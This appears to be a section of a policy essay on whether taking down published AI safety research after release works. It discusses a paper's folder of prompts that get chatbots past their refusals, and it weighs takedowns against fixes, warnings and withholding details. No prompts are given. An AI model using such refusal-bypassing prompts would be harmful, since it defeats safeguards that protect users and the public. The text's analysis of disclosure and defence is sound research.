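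Attackers don't necessarily use what others rediscover, though. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found confirmed attacks on only 14 of the 1,061 flaws it attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, according to Joos (2026). That is 1.3 per cent, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. These counts leave out undetected attacks, but they suggest finding a flaw is often not the hardest part of using it.

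The software evidence applies best to prompts that get around a chatbot's refusals, because huge numbers of people try to trick the same few chatbots. It is less useful for findings that required an unreleased model or a large laboratory, such as the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, because a rival without similar resources may be unable to make the same discovery for a long time.

Even if rediscovery is certain, a delay is useful if it gives defenders enough time to act. Three months would be plenty for a developer to retrain a chatbot, but far too little to replace the encryption in every bank. Officials who defend a takedown on these grounds should be able to say what defenders will do with the time.

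### Does recall discourage later research?

The claim that control after publication deters researchers is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Abel quotes James Bamford, who told Congress in 1983 that there would be "total anarchy for historians and scholars" if one administration could recall what another had released, and an archivist at Duke University, who called the withdrawals at the National Archives "a breathtaking assault" on his profession's principles. Neither quotation shows that anyone stopped working, and Bamford published anyway.

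The evidence about how people behave under other kinds of pressure is somewhat better. Hobbs and Roberts cite a study of Chinese journalists in which vague limits led cautious writers to censor themselves. They also cite research suggesting that censorship gives people abroad less reason to contribute to social media, because they lose part of their audience. An AI researcher at an American or British university faces much milder risks than a Chinese journalist. The case closest to AI is probably MIT's decision to pause mailing its cryptography paper in 1977, but that followed a warning about export law, not a recall.

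The possibility of recall might encourage publication. A nervous manager may approve a report if she believes she can take it down later, and refuse if she thinks release is permanent, so banning all recalls could lead to more secrecy. But her confidence would be misplaced whenever recall doesn't work. Staged release does let her change her mind, because she can still withhold the later parts.

To measure the deterrent effect, someone would have to compare what researchers studied before and after a recall with what similar researchers elsewhere studied over the same period. No one appears to have done this for AI safety, and it would be difficult because there have been few recalls and researchers rarely announce that they have dropped a topic. For now, deterrence is a reason for caution, but it is too uncertain to decide a close case.

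### A model with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people might misuse the folder of prompts from the chatbot paper and 40 of them have already saved it. Those 40 would still have the prompts after a takedown.

Of the remaining 60, 30 would find the folder later if it stayed online. The takedown stops half of them, or 15. But the publicity leads 10 of the other 30 to look for the folder, and 5 of them find it. The takedown therefore reduces the number of potential misusers with the folder by 10. If the publicity leads all 30 to look, 15 find it, and the takedown doesn't reduce the number at all.

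In general, let *F* be the number who would have found the folder anyway and *N* the number who would not. Let *b* be the share of searchers whom the takedown stops, and *r* the share of *N* whom publicity sends looking. The gain is

*G* = *bF* − *r*(1 − *b*)*N*

Raising *b* stops more of the people who would have searched anyway and more of those whom the publicity attracts. If a takedown stops 80 per cent of searchers, it stops 24 of the 30 who would have searched anyway. Even if publicity sends all of the other 30 looking, only 6 of them succeed, so the takedown still prevents at least 18 on balance. If it stops only 20 per cent, it stops 6 of the first 30, and that gain disappears once publicity sends 8 of the other 30 looking.

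The result also depends heavily on how many people hear about the takedown. If the news reaches 300 potential misusers who would otherwise never have found the paper, the gain vanishes when only one in ten of them looks for it. Rediscovery also reduces the gain. In the original example, if 5 of the 15 people the takedown stopped get an equivalent method from someone else within a year, the gain falls from 10 to 5.

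The takedown also keeps the folder from defenders, people who would have used it to improve safeguards. Suppose 80 defenders would have found it later, and the takedown stops half of them. It has then kept the folder from a net 10 misusers and from 40 defenders, which is worthwhile only if keeping one misuser away is worth more than four defenders' access. If the defenders obey the order and all 80 stay away, the ratio rises to eight defenders per misuser. If only 40 are stopped and the authors privately send the folder to 20 of them, it falls to two.

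For a real paper, officials would be guessing at most of these quantities. The model also treats every misuser alike, which is a serious simplification. A takedown that stops 29 idle experimenters but misses one competent group has a high *b* and may have prevented very little harm. The model does show that neither the number of surviving copies nor the number of page views can settle whether a takedown was worthwhile.

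### When late control can still help

The gain is largest when few potential misusers have a copy, the takedown stops most people who search for the material, and hardly anyone hears about it. For example, a laboratory might accidentally post a large dataset that took months of experiments to produce. By the next morning, the host's records show three downloads, all from universities. The host removes the file without comment, and the laboratory rings the three people and asks them to delete it. With the invented 95 per cent chance of success for each copy, the laboratory would get all three copies deleted about 86 per cent of the time.

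Acting early keeps the number of copies small. If the dataset is large and took a lot of work to produce, *b* stays high for longer, because someone who remembers the experiment still can't reproduce the data from memory. A cooperative host removes the most convenient copy and can often tell the laboratory how many others exist. The host's cooperation also makes a lawsuit unnecessary, which keeps *r* low. A polite request has a similar advantage over a threat, because people who receive threats tend to call lawyers and journalists.

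Removing the file would be pointless if the same information were easy to find elsewhere, as it was for most of the federal maps that RAND examined after 2001. A quick search could show whether it is before anyone requests removal. Careful review takes longer, though, and an official who spends two weeks deciding whether the material is dangerous may reach the right answer after many people have downloaded it. Hosts could agree in advance to suspend a file for a day or two while someone checks it, and then restore it by default.

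AI safety papers seldom meet these conditions. Researchers usually want attention and announce their work the day it is published. A method for getting around a model's refusals may fit in one sentence that any reader can remember and repost. Control after publication is therefore much more likely to work for data or model weights released by accident than for a finished paper.

### Fixing, warning and holding back

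Fixing the flaw is usually better than recalling the paper because it also works against people who already have copies. In the invented example, 40 potential misusers saved the folder and another 30 would find it later if nobody did anything, for a total of 70. The takedown with modest publicity reduces that to 60. A repair that makes the prompts useless to four people in five leaves only 14 with a working method, and defenders can still read the paper.

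Repairs have their own risks. Jericho explains that when one company fixes a flaw that another company's product shares, an attacker can study the update and use what he learns against the other product. Bagnall warned that language models make it easier to build an attack from an update or an announcement, which he saw as a reason to coordinate fixes even if developers give up on secrecy. Attackers are also getting faster. According to Joos, among flaws with confirmed attacks, the median time from disclosure to the first attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, and about 23 per cent were attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

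When a repair will take years, officials can warn the people exposed. The NSA did this in December 2026, when it called the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Such a warning carries an idea hazard, but unlike the publicity around a takedown, it gives defenders something to act on.

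A warning also makes a quiet takedown nearly impossible, so officials may have to choose one or the other. For the chatbot paper, a warning would be better if laboratory suppliers could use it to spot suspicious orders. It would do less good if nobody outside the chatbot's developer could act on it.

Authors can also withhold details they haven't released. Under the kernel's rules, a bug found with AI counts as public, but the finder should mention only that a reproducer (a program that triggers the bug) exists, and not share it. Nobody has to recall the reproducer, because the finder never shared it. But withholding it makes the claim harder for other researchers to check, and a capable attacker may be able to write one anyway. It will probably delay attackers less as models get better at writing reproducers.

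These measures work well together when the chatbot runs on its developer's servers. The developer fixes the refusals, and the authors keep their remaining prompts private until the fix is finished. If people run downloaded copies of the model, the authors could warn them and withhold whatever they haven't published. Asking the host to remove the folder might still be worthwhile if the host's records show that only a handful of people have downloaded it.
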